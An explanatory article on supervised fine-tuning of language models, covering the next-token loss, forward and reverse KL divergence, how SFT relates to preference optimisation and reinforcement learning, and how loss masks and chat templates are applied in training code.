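# Supervised fine-tuning: its objective, its loss mask and its relation to other post-training methods

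## Language models, next-token prediction and post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to respond to people. A developer collects example conversations, each with a prompt and a good response, and trains the model to predict the response piece by piece. SFT is one of several post-training methods, which developers apply after a model's first and much longer round of training on general text. Others include reinforcement learning, preference optimisation and distillation. The literature mostly treats these methods as separate subjects under historical labels, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises comparisons between them for therefore focusing on formulas and overlooking behaviour. Yet all of these methods change the probabilities that a model gives to the next piece of text.

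### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes six open models. Five have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest, meant for phones, has a vocabulary of 64,256 and so needs more tokens for the same text.

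Given the tokens so far, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because they must sum to one, raising a single logit takes probability away from every other token.

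To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it and starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and everything before it in the response is $y_{<t}$, so the factor for position $t$ in the response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1. A 500-token response with probability 0.5 per token has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Taking logarithms avoids this problem by turning the product into a sum.

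### Loss, gradient and the two KL divergences

Minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text is the negative log-likelihood. For the three-token response it is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30, with natural logarithms as everywhere below. The number is zero if the model was certain of every token and grows as the text becomes more surprising to it. This is the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$, and training lowers it by gradient steps:

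$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Each training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ controls how far. Practical optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step, but the loop stays the same throughout training. According to Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, a refresher for a course on post-training, the stages differ instead in their masking, sampling, batching, data and engineering.

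Cross-entropy generalises the negative log-likelihood to targets that spread their probability over several tokens. For a target distribution $p$ and a model distribution $\pi$, it is $H(p,\pi) = -\sum_v p(v)\log \pi(v)$. Ordinary training uses a one-hot target, with all the probability on the token that occurred, so every term but one vanishes and $-\log \pi(y_t)$ remains. The general form matters later, when the target comes from another model and has probability on many tokens at once. It also splits in a useful way:

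$$H(p,\pi) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term is the entropy of the target, which measures how unpredictable the target is and cannot be reduced by changing the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using $\pi$ when the true distribution is $p$. Lowering the average cross-entropy over a large body of text therefore means lowering the KL divergence from the process that produced the text to the model.

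KL divergence depends on which distribution does the averaging. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{\pi(v)}$, averages over the target's samples. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, swaps the two and averages over the model's own. Suppose that people answer some question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while a model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

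- forward KL $= 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$,
- reverse KL $= 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$.

The gap widens as the model's probability of "no" falls towards zero. Forward KL grows without limit, because half of the target's samples are "no" and the model gives that answer almost no probability. Reverse KL levels off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because it averages over the model's own samples, which almost never include "no". Reverse KL is infinite when the model gives any probability to an answer that the target excludes. If people only ever answer "yes", for example, the same 0.9/0.1 model has an infinite reverse KL but a forward KL of just 0.11.

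### What pretraining produces

Pretraining applies the next-token loss to every token in a very large body of text. The text needs no human labels because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows. For this reason, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, class pretraining as self-supervised learning. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens, including images.

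The result is a base model, which continues documents. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more requests of the same kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it returned three more story assignments. When they asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped.

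In these cases, the model was doing what it had been trained to do. On the web, an instruction to write a story often appears in a list of writing exercises and is followed by another exercise, so a model that closely matches web text should give that continuation substantial probability. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to GPT-3's training objective, since predicting the next word of internet text is different from doing what the user wants.

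A base model can often produce the right answer but surrounds it with irrelevant text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush at once, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. In Lambert's example, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, answered in two sentences and stopped. GPT-3 did answer the question about the code in roughly half of its attempts, and Ouyang and colleagues had picked their prompts to illustrate the failure.

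Changing the context alone recovers some of this ability. Human judges preferred the post-trained 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when a few worked examples preceded GPT-3's prompt. OpenAI said its post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That description was reasonable in 2022 but fits later systems less well, because their developers use post-training to build long reasoning and tool use as well as polite behavior.

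### The usual order of stages

Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. SFT teaches the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions. Preference fine-tuning shifts the model towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code.

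The InstructGPT models of Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in all, and a separate reward model learned from the rankings to give any response a score. In the last step the fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted it to increase the average of

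$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The second term penalises drift from the reference model, with a strength $\beta$ that the developer sets. Because the model being trained generates the responses, the average penalty is $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. SFT, in contrast, minimises the forward KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model.

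In this early pipeline, reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public language benchmarks, so the team added ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text to the same stage and recovered much of the drop. During the SFT stage, loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving, and the team trained for sixteen passes.

SFT on the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Yet labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

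Olmo 3 is an unusually well-documented example of current practice because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints of every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then ran a midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, which deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, followed by a stage on long documents. Base models of this generation have therefore been trained on plenty of text in which questions are answered, and they should show GPT-3's habit less often.

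The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through three post-training stages. SFT comes first, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and then RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the sizes for the 7-billion-parameter model: about 2.3 million reasoning traces for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the traces, whereas OpenAI paid contractors to write its SFT examples in 2022. The reinforcement learning stage omits the KL penalty. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training from pretraining through the long-document stage took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to choose settings.

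Other developers use the same general outline but arrange the stages differently. DeepSeek describes the "standard paradigm" as SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades text that the student has written. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation before reinforcement learning. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), SFT is a short phase that establishes response formats and initial reasoning, and most further development comes from reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice, with the second round of SFT using the best outputs of the model produced by the first round of reinforcement learning.

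The K2 Team reversed the usual order of SFT and reinforcement learning for its largest model. It trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and ran SFT last, to fix gaps such as unfamiliar tool formats. SFT isn't strictly necessary either. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a family of models, RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. SFT conventionally comes first for good reasons, chiefly that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model sometimes does already.

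### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and may receive a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Language models fit this description closely. The state is the text so far, $(x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$, which is added to the end of the text to form the new state. The policy is the softmax distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, so it doesn't indicate which tokens contributed to it.

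Each token changes the state from which the model chooses later tokens, so a small shift in probability early in a response can lead to a quite different text. The source of the training text therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues call training off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as a contractor or a stronger model, and on-policy when the current model has just written the text. Off-policy text can show the model behaviour that it would rarely produce by itself, while on-policy text contains the states that the model reaches in use, including its mistakes.

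SFT looks like a policy update too. It takes a response that someone else wrote and makes each of its tokens more probable in its state. One can write a more general step that moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with a weight $w_t$ for each token. A positive weight pushes the token's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and a token with weight zero drops out of the sum. SFT gives every response token the same positive weight. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, sample $y$ from the model and let the reward set the weights, while DPO raises one response of a pair and lowers the other. Distillation can replace the single observed token with a teacher's whole distribution. Lambert sums up the field as different data and different objectives with one underlying goal, to move the model's distribution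 over responses towards the behaviour that its developers want. The formula suggests a stronger claim, about the mechanism as well as the goal. How much of post-training is one update with different data, weights and targets?

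## What supervised fine-tuning optimises

SFT is the plainest case of that update. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. The model reads the prompt, but a mask keeps the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

Suppose that the prompt is "Capital of France ?" and the demonstration consists of "Paris", a full stop and an end marker, at which generation stops. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is

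$$0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105 \approx 1.022.$$

The whole response has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, and $-\log 0.36$ is the same 1.022. About two-thirds of the loss comes from "Paris", the token to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

### The gradient on the logits

The softmax formula splits the loss for one token into two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -z_{y_t} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

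Now differentiate with respect to the logit $z_v$ of any token $v$. The first part contributes −1 if $v$ is the demonstrated token and nothing otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_v} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the model's probability for $v$. So

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t],$$

the predicted probability minus the one-hot target. To follow one step for "Paris", suppose that three other tokens share the remaining probability, and that the step moves each logit directly by minus its gradient.

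| First token | Probability before | Gradient on logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.67 |
| The | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| It | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.11 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 |

The step raises the target token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Here "The" would probably have begun a correct answer, "The capital of France is Paris", but its logit falls six times as far as that of "Lyon".

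The gradient for the demonstrated token is its probability minus one, which is −0.5 for "Paris" and −0.1 for the end marker. It would be −0.99 for a demonstrated token with probability 0.01. Low-probability tokens therefore dominate the update, and *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) warns that these large updates can be disruptive. Several variants of SFT give such tokens less weight.

In a real network the logits can't move independently because they depend on the same parameters, so a training step on one demonstration also changes the probabilities of other responses. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, measured these changes in models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Rephrasings of the demonstrated answer became more probable early in training and less probable later, while ungrammatical responses became less probable throughout.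 Ren attributes the early rise to the similarity between the texts, which means that raising the demonstration's probability also raises that of its rephrasings. As the model becomes nearly certain of the demonstration, this effect weakens and the downward pressure on all other responses outweighs it.

Ren also tracked the probability of mismatched pairs, in which the answer to one training question followed a different question, and found that it kept rising. Ren offers this as a possible explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase from its training data in the wrong context.

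### What the optimum copies

A single demonstration pulls its first token towards probability one. Different demonstrations of the same prompt pull in different directions, and the optimum is the point at which the pulls balance. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the demonstrations, including any filtering by the developer. At the first token, the average logit gradient over many demonstrations is

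$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) - q(v \mid x),$$

which is zero when the model's probability equals the token's frequency in the data. If 70 contractors in 100 begin with "Paris" and 30 begin with "The", the balance is at 0.7 and 0.3.

For whole responses, the expected loss splits in the same way as the cross-entropy did:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

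Training cannot change the demonstrators' entropy $H(q)$, so minimising the expected loss, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation, is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves this equivalence. With enough capacity, data and training, the optimum is a copy of $q$, including the demonstrators' errors, habits and proportions.

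*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that reverse KL suits a developer who wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others. But minimising reverse KL requires new answers from the model, whereas SFT needs only the dataset.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that a one-hot target treats the observed token as the only correct one, although the data rarely justifies this. Each term in the loss does treat it that way, but the target averaged over many demonstrations of the same prompt is $q$, which can spread probability over many answers. The objection applies most strongly to real datasets, where a typical prompt appears once. Training on that prompt alone would move the model towards probability one on a single response, and only what the model learns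 from similar prompts limits this. Fitting individual demonstrations in this way would explain why InstructGPT's held-out loss worsened after the first pass through the data.

A model that copies the demonstrators imperfectly also tends to be more uncertain than they are. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, note that at a minimum of the loss, scaling all the logits slightly up or down brings no improvement, so the model's average entropy on its training data equals its training loss. Since that loss is the demonstrators' entropy, $H(q)$, plus the remaining divergence, the model's entropy exceeds theirs by exactly the divergence. If the demonstrators' entropy is 0.6 and the remaining divergence is 0.1, the model's entropy is 0.7. The equality between entropy and loss held closely in OLMo 2 models of several sizes, both after pretraining and after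 SFT. An imperfect copy therefore tends to put some probability on text that the demonstrators wouldn't write.

### Two good answers

Suppose that half the demonstrators answer "Paris." and half answer "The capital of France is Paris." The optimal model gives each answer probability 0.5, and the expected loss cannot fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The model doesn't blend the two sentences, because it predicts each token from the ones before it.

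A model that always gave the short answer would serve its users just as well, but its expected loss would be infinite. Even if it assigned probability 0.99 to the short answer and 0.01 to the long one, its expected loss would be 2.31, more than three times the minimum. SFT thus penalises a model for specialising in one of two equally good answers. If nine in ten demonstrators prefer the short form, the optimal model gives it nine times in ten, whether or not anyone intended the model to copy that ratio.

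### Wrong demonstrations

If the answer is "Paris" in 70% of the demonstrations and "Lyon" in 30%, a perfectly fitted model outputs "Lyon" 30% of the time. The average gradient is then zero, so further training does not correct this.

The developer can still sharpen the model's distribution at sampling time by dividing the logits by a temperature below one before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.25, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.97 and 0.03. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for a model that learns from several experts, each equally likely to label any input. The cross-entropy optimum is the average of the experts' distributions, so its average reward cannot exceed that of the best expert. Sampling at low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts, which can achieve a higher average reward than the best expert.

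Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training 50-million-parameter models on the moves of human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when sampled almost deterministically. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players, which they attributed to less diverse play.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that sampling at a low temperature corrects the demonstrators' errors only if those errors are uncorrelated. If the wrong answers about France's capital are scattered over many cities, "Paris" can be the most common answer with only 40% of the demonstrations. If 60% of the demonstrators make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model nearly certain to repeat it.

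Training may filter out some errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would put half its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) put 59% on the correct solution. When one false rule generated the errors, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes, and close to half once solution lengths were equal. In larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 5 percentage points above half to 7 below when the model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. In a separate experiment, one simple false rule did lose probability, so an error's consistency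 alone doesn't determine whether it survives training. These results come from pretraining, but SFT uses the same loss, so systematic errors seem more dangerous than random ones there too.

Fine-tuning experiments have produced conflicting results on how much error in the training data a model can tolerate. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lost much of its accuracy and safety when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, improved about as much when trained on reasoning examples a quarter of which were entirely flawed as when trained on correct examples written by humans.

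The starting points explain part of the difference. GPT-4o was already nearly perfect on the test questions and had little room to improve, while Gemma 2B had much to gain. *Shape of Thought* also suggests that the flawed examples helped because another model had written them, so the text was closer to what Gemma would produce itself. Neither result contradicts the mathematics, because the optimum describes behaviour after unlimited training, on prompts like those in the data. Copying the training data would make about 10% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, so a broader loss of safety must come from how the model generalises.

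### One demonstration, thousands of good answers

A mathematical problem may have millions of valid written solutions, and an SFT dataset typically shows one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that the aim in such cases is to produce any good answer, which doesn't require matching the demonstrator's distribution. Maximum likelihood produces good answers by matching that distribution, which is a harder goal. It does so efficiently if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known class $\Pi$. With $m$ perfect demonstrations, the shortfall in accuracy is then at most of order $\log|\Pi|/m$. But this assumption requires a model of how particular people write their solutions. A weaker assumption is that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small class.

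Under the weaker assumption, maximum likelihood can fail completely. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which every answer is either 0 or 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The first rule is the true one, so every demonstration is 0, which fits both rules. Maximum likelihood copies the 0 for prompts in the data, but answers to unseen prompts don't affect the training loss, so a policy that answers 1 to them has the same loss as one that answers 0. A larger dataset doesn't help if most test prompts are still new.

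A different learner avoids this problem by looking for answers that many of the surviving rules accept. It gives each candidate rule a weight and outputs the answer accepted by the rules with the greatest total weight. After seeing a demonstration, it discards every rule that rejects the demonstration and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer. The total weight never grows, but each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so with 1,024 candidate rules the learner can make at most ten mistakes.

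Nobody can list the candidate rules for a large language model in this way. The failure theorem also proves only that some maximum-likelihood policy fails, and fine-tuning a pretrained network doesn't select among such policies at random. The theorem does show that maximising likelihood doesn't guarantee generalisation by itself, so successful generalisation must depend on something else, such as the network's architecture or pretraining.

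*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) develops a general theory of what a learner can achieve when each example reveals one of several correct answers. With such demonstrations, whether a class of rules is learnable can depend on whether some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, unlike in standard classification.

### What the loss leaves out

The formula contains no measure of correctness. If someone replaced every "Paris" in the dataset with "Lyon", the formula would stay the same and its optimum would move to "Lyon". *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method that trains robots and other agents to imitate an expert's actions without an explicit reward. Both depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. In SFT, whoever writes or selects the data judges what is good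 before training begins.

The SFT loss also does not penalise moving away from the starting model, as InstructGPT's PPO objective did. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not appear in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, so the starting weights matter only because gradient descent begins from them. To limit forgetting and overfitting, Xiao and Zhu recommend a small learning rate, early stopping, regularisation and varied data. Regularisation can add a penalty to the loss, while the other measures change only the training procedure.

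A model can also produce the same text for different reasons, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Suppose the demonstrations name the capitals of France, Britain, Italy and Spain. A model that has learned to name the capital can reach the same loss as one that has learned to name the largest city, because Paris, London, Rome and Madrid are both. The two models would give different answers for Turkey, where the capital is Ankara and the largest city is Istanbul. A demonstration from Turkey would separate these two rules, but some other rules would still fit.

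### The same loss in continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on more documents, often from a field such as medicine or law. It uses the same next-token loss. Xiao and Zhu treat the prompt and response as one sequence, whose log-probability is

$$\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Ordinary language-model training counts both terms, and SFT drops the first. The larger difference is in the data, which determines the distribution $q$ that the optimum matches. Continued pretraining on geography textbooks makes "Paris" more probable where a textbook would use the word, while SFT makes it more probable as an answer to a relevant question.

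SFT also needs far less text. Xiao and Zhu describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples made Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model competitive with models that had gone through much more fine-tuning. Like OpenAI, they suggest that the base model could already produce good responses but gave them too little probability.

Zucchet and Linderman's measurements show that the target changes between pretraining and SFT. After pretraining, the OLMo 2 models' entropy matched their loss on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, but after SFT it matched only on the fine-tuning data. The boundary between the two stages is less clear when developers put instructions and answers into the later part of pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did. The same question and answer can then appear in both stages, which differ mainly in which tokens count in the loss.

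## The loss mask: which tokens count

A loss mask has one entry $m_t$ for each token: 1 if the prediction of that token counts in the loss, and 0 if it doesn't. If $s$ is the prompt and response joined into one sequence, the masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}).$$

When every entry in the loss mask is 1, the loss is the pretraining loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(x, y)$. Setting the prompt's entries to 0 removes the prompt's term, $-\log \pi_\theta(x)$, and leaves the SFT loss.

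The prompt's term is often larger than the response's. Suppose the model gives the four tokens of "Capital of France ?" probabilities of 0.002, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, whose product is 0.0001. The prompt then contributes 9.21 to a total loss of 10.23, and the response only 1.02, so without a mask 90% of the loss would come from the question. Most of that comes from the word "Capital", which is hard to predict because a question can open with almost anything. The model has no need to predict it, because the user will type it. Long prompts can also dominate the loss because they contain so many tokens. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token response, where about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss belong to the prompt.

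Weights between 0 and 1 are possible too. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set a weight for prompt tokens, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024). Most training code offers only 0 and 1. Experiments don't always favour 0 for the prompt.

### How training code applies the mask

The model reads the whole sequence in one pass and predicts the next token at every position. The correct answers, called labels, are therefore the input shifted by one position. In the table, a start marker comes first so that the model has something from which to predict "Capital".

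| Token just read | Label | Probability | Loss | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | Capital | 0.002 | 6.215 | 0 |
| Capital | of | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| of | France | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0 |
| France | ? | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| ? | Paris | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Paris | . | 0.8 | 0.223 | 1 |
| . | end marker | 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 |

To apply the mask, the code replaces each label that shouldn't count with a special value. In PyTorch, the library used for most of this training, that value is −100 by default. The cross-entropy function skips these positions, both when it adds up the losses and when it counts tokens for the average.

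The question mark is part of the prompt, but the prediction made there counts because its label is "Paris". The mask therefore has to line up with the labels, not the inputs, and it is easy to be off by one. Sample code in AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* does this correctly by removing the last token from the inputs and the first entry from both the labels and the mask. A worked example in *Stage 1*, NVIDIA's guide to fine-tuning its Nemotron 3 Nano model, shifts the mask the wrong way. The sequence is A B C D E, and the response starts at C. The labels are B, C, D, E and a blank, so the mask should be 0 1 1 1 0. The guide prints 0 0 0 1 1, which would skip C and D and count the blank.

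Some libraries shift the labels internally, and Raschka warns that a developer who also shifts them by hand can lose the first response token. In the example, that token is "Paris", the only one that contains the answer. Dropping it would reduce the loss from 1.02 to 0.33, so the training log would look better. Raschka recommends decoding one batch and printing the tokens, labels and mask side by side before a long run.

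### What the mask leaves in place

A token whose label is masked stays in the input. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes each position's internal representation using those of earlier positions, an operation known as attention. To predict "Paris", the model uses its representation of "France". The loss on "Paris" therefore depends on the parameters that produced that representation, and the gradient flows back through the representation to those parameters. As a result, SFT can teach the model to use questions better without training it to write them.

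For the same reason, masking saves little computation. The model still has to process the full prompt and keep the results in memory. One saving is possible at the end of the network, where the model computes logits. According to *SFT Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for the widely used training library TRL, the default loss skips this step at positions with ignored labels, which lowers peak memory use.

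The word "mask" has other meanings in this field. A causal attention mask stops each position from reading later tokens, since otherwise the model could look up the token it has to predict. It applies to both the prompt and the response, and pretraining uses it too. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by masked-word prediction, which means recovering hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. BERT's loss counted only the hidden words, whereas the SFT loss ignores prompt tokens that the model can read.

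Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO also have a clipping mask. These methods often make several updates on the same batch of sampled text. Once an update has moved a token's probability far enough in the direction that increases the expected reward, clipping sets that token's gradient to zero. The set of clipped tokens depends on the current model and changes during training, while the loss mask in SFT is fixed before training starts.

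### Template tokens and the end of a turn

A chat template turns a list of messages into a single text by putting a role header before each message, to show who is speaking, and an end-of-turn token after it. A sensible rule for masking is to count in the loss only the tokens that the model will have to write when people use it. These are the assistant's reply and the end-of-turn token after it, since the application supplies the user's message and the header that opens the assistant's turn.

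Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 201* shows a loss mask token by token for a conversation with a system message, two questions and two answers. The conversation is 100 tokens long, including the template. By default, only the second answer and its end-of-turn token count toward the loss, for a total of 32 tokens. The header before that answer has weight 0.

If the mask leaves out the end-of-turn token, the model isn't trained on when to stop. Raschka warns in *why prompt templates matter* that it may finish its answer and then write the user's next message. The token can be masked by accident because of padding, the filler tokens that bring the sequences in a batch to equal length. Padding should always be masked, but when a model has no padding token of its own, TRL uses the end-of-sequence token instead, and code that masks every copy of that token also masks the real one. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.formatting_utils*,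 a reference page for data-preparation code, describes a fix in which the code finds the unbroken run of these tokens at the end of the sequence, keeps the first and masks the rest.

Practice varies on whether the loss includes the assistant's role header. In Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, the training template for Google's Gemma models leaves the header out because the model doesn't generate it. A sample template in *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of how it trained its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, includes it. Including the header probably does little harm. It is the same few tokens every time, so the model soon predicts it almost perfectly and its gradient nearly vanishes, though it does make the average loss look lower. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the template tokens out of the loss, even though it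 includes the user's instruction.

An empty reasoning block can do more damage. Some models can answer with or without written reasoning. When reasoning is off, the template inserts an opening reasoning marker followed immediately by a closing one. NVIDIA warns that if these tokens count toward the loss, the model learns to close its reasoning as soon as it has opened it. NVIDIA's code has an option to mask them, which is off by default. To find them, the code formats the conversation up to the assistant's turn twice, with and without the text that the template adds before generation, and takes the difference. It masks that text only if the turn begins with all of it. A partial match stays in the loss because it doesn't show where the template ends and the message begins.

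### System messages, user messages and earlier replies

A system message holds the developer's instructions to the model, such as a role to play. The application supplies it, so it gets a mask of 0, but it must remain in the input. A bug in Hugging Face's data processing deleted the custom system messages from all of SmolLM3's training examples. Staff noticed the problem only when they asked the model to talk like a pirate and it didn't. Benchmark scores had looked fine and didn't change after the fix.

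User messages also get a mask of 0. In *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, the alignment researcher Sam Marks calls training on the whole transcript by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. A friend of his made it in 2021 with a customer service model, which then repeated a sexual comment a user had once written to it during a demonstration to a potential customer. In a reply to the post, another researcher describes finding the same mistake with an interpretability tool, which showed that a model made oddly strong predictions about what the human would say before the human had said anything.

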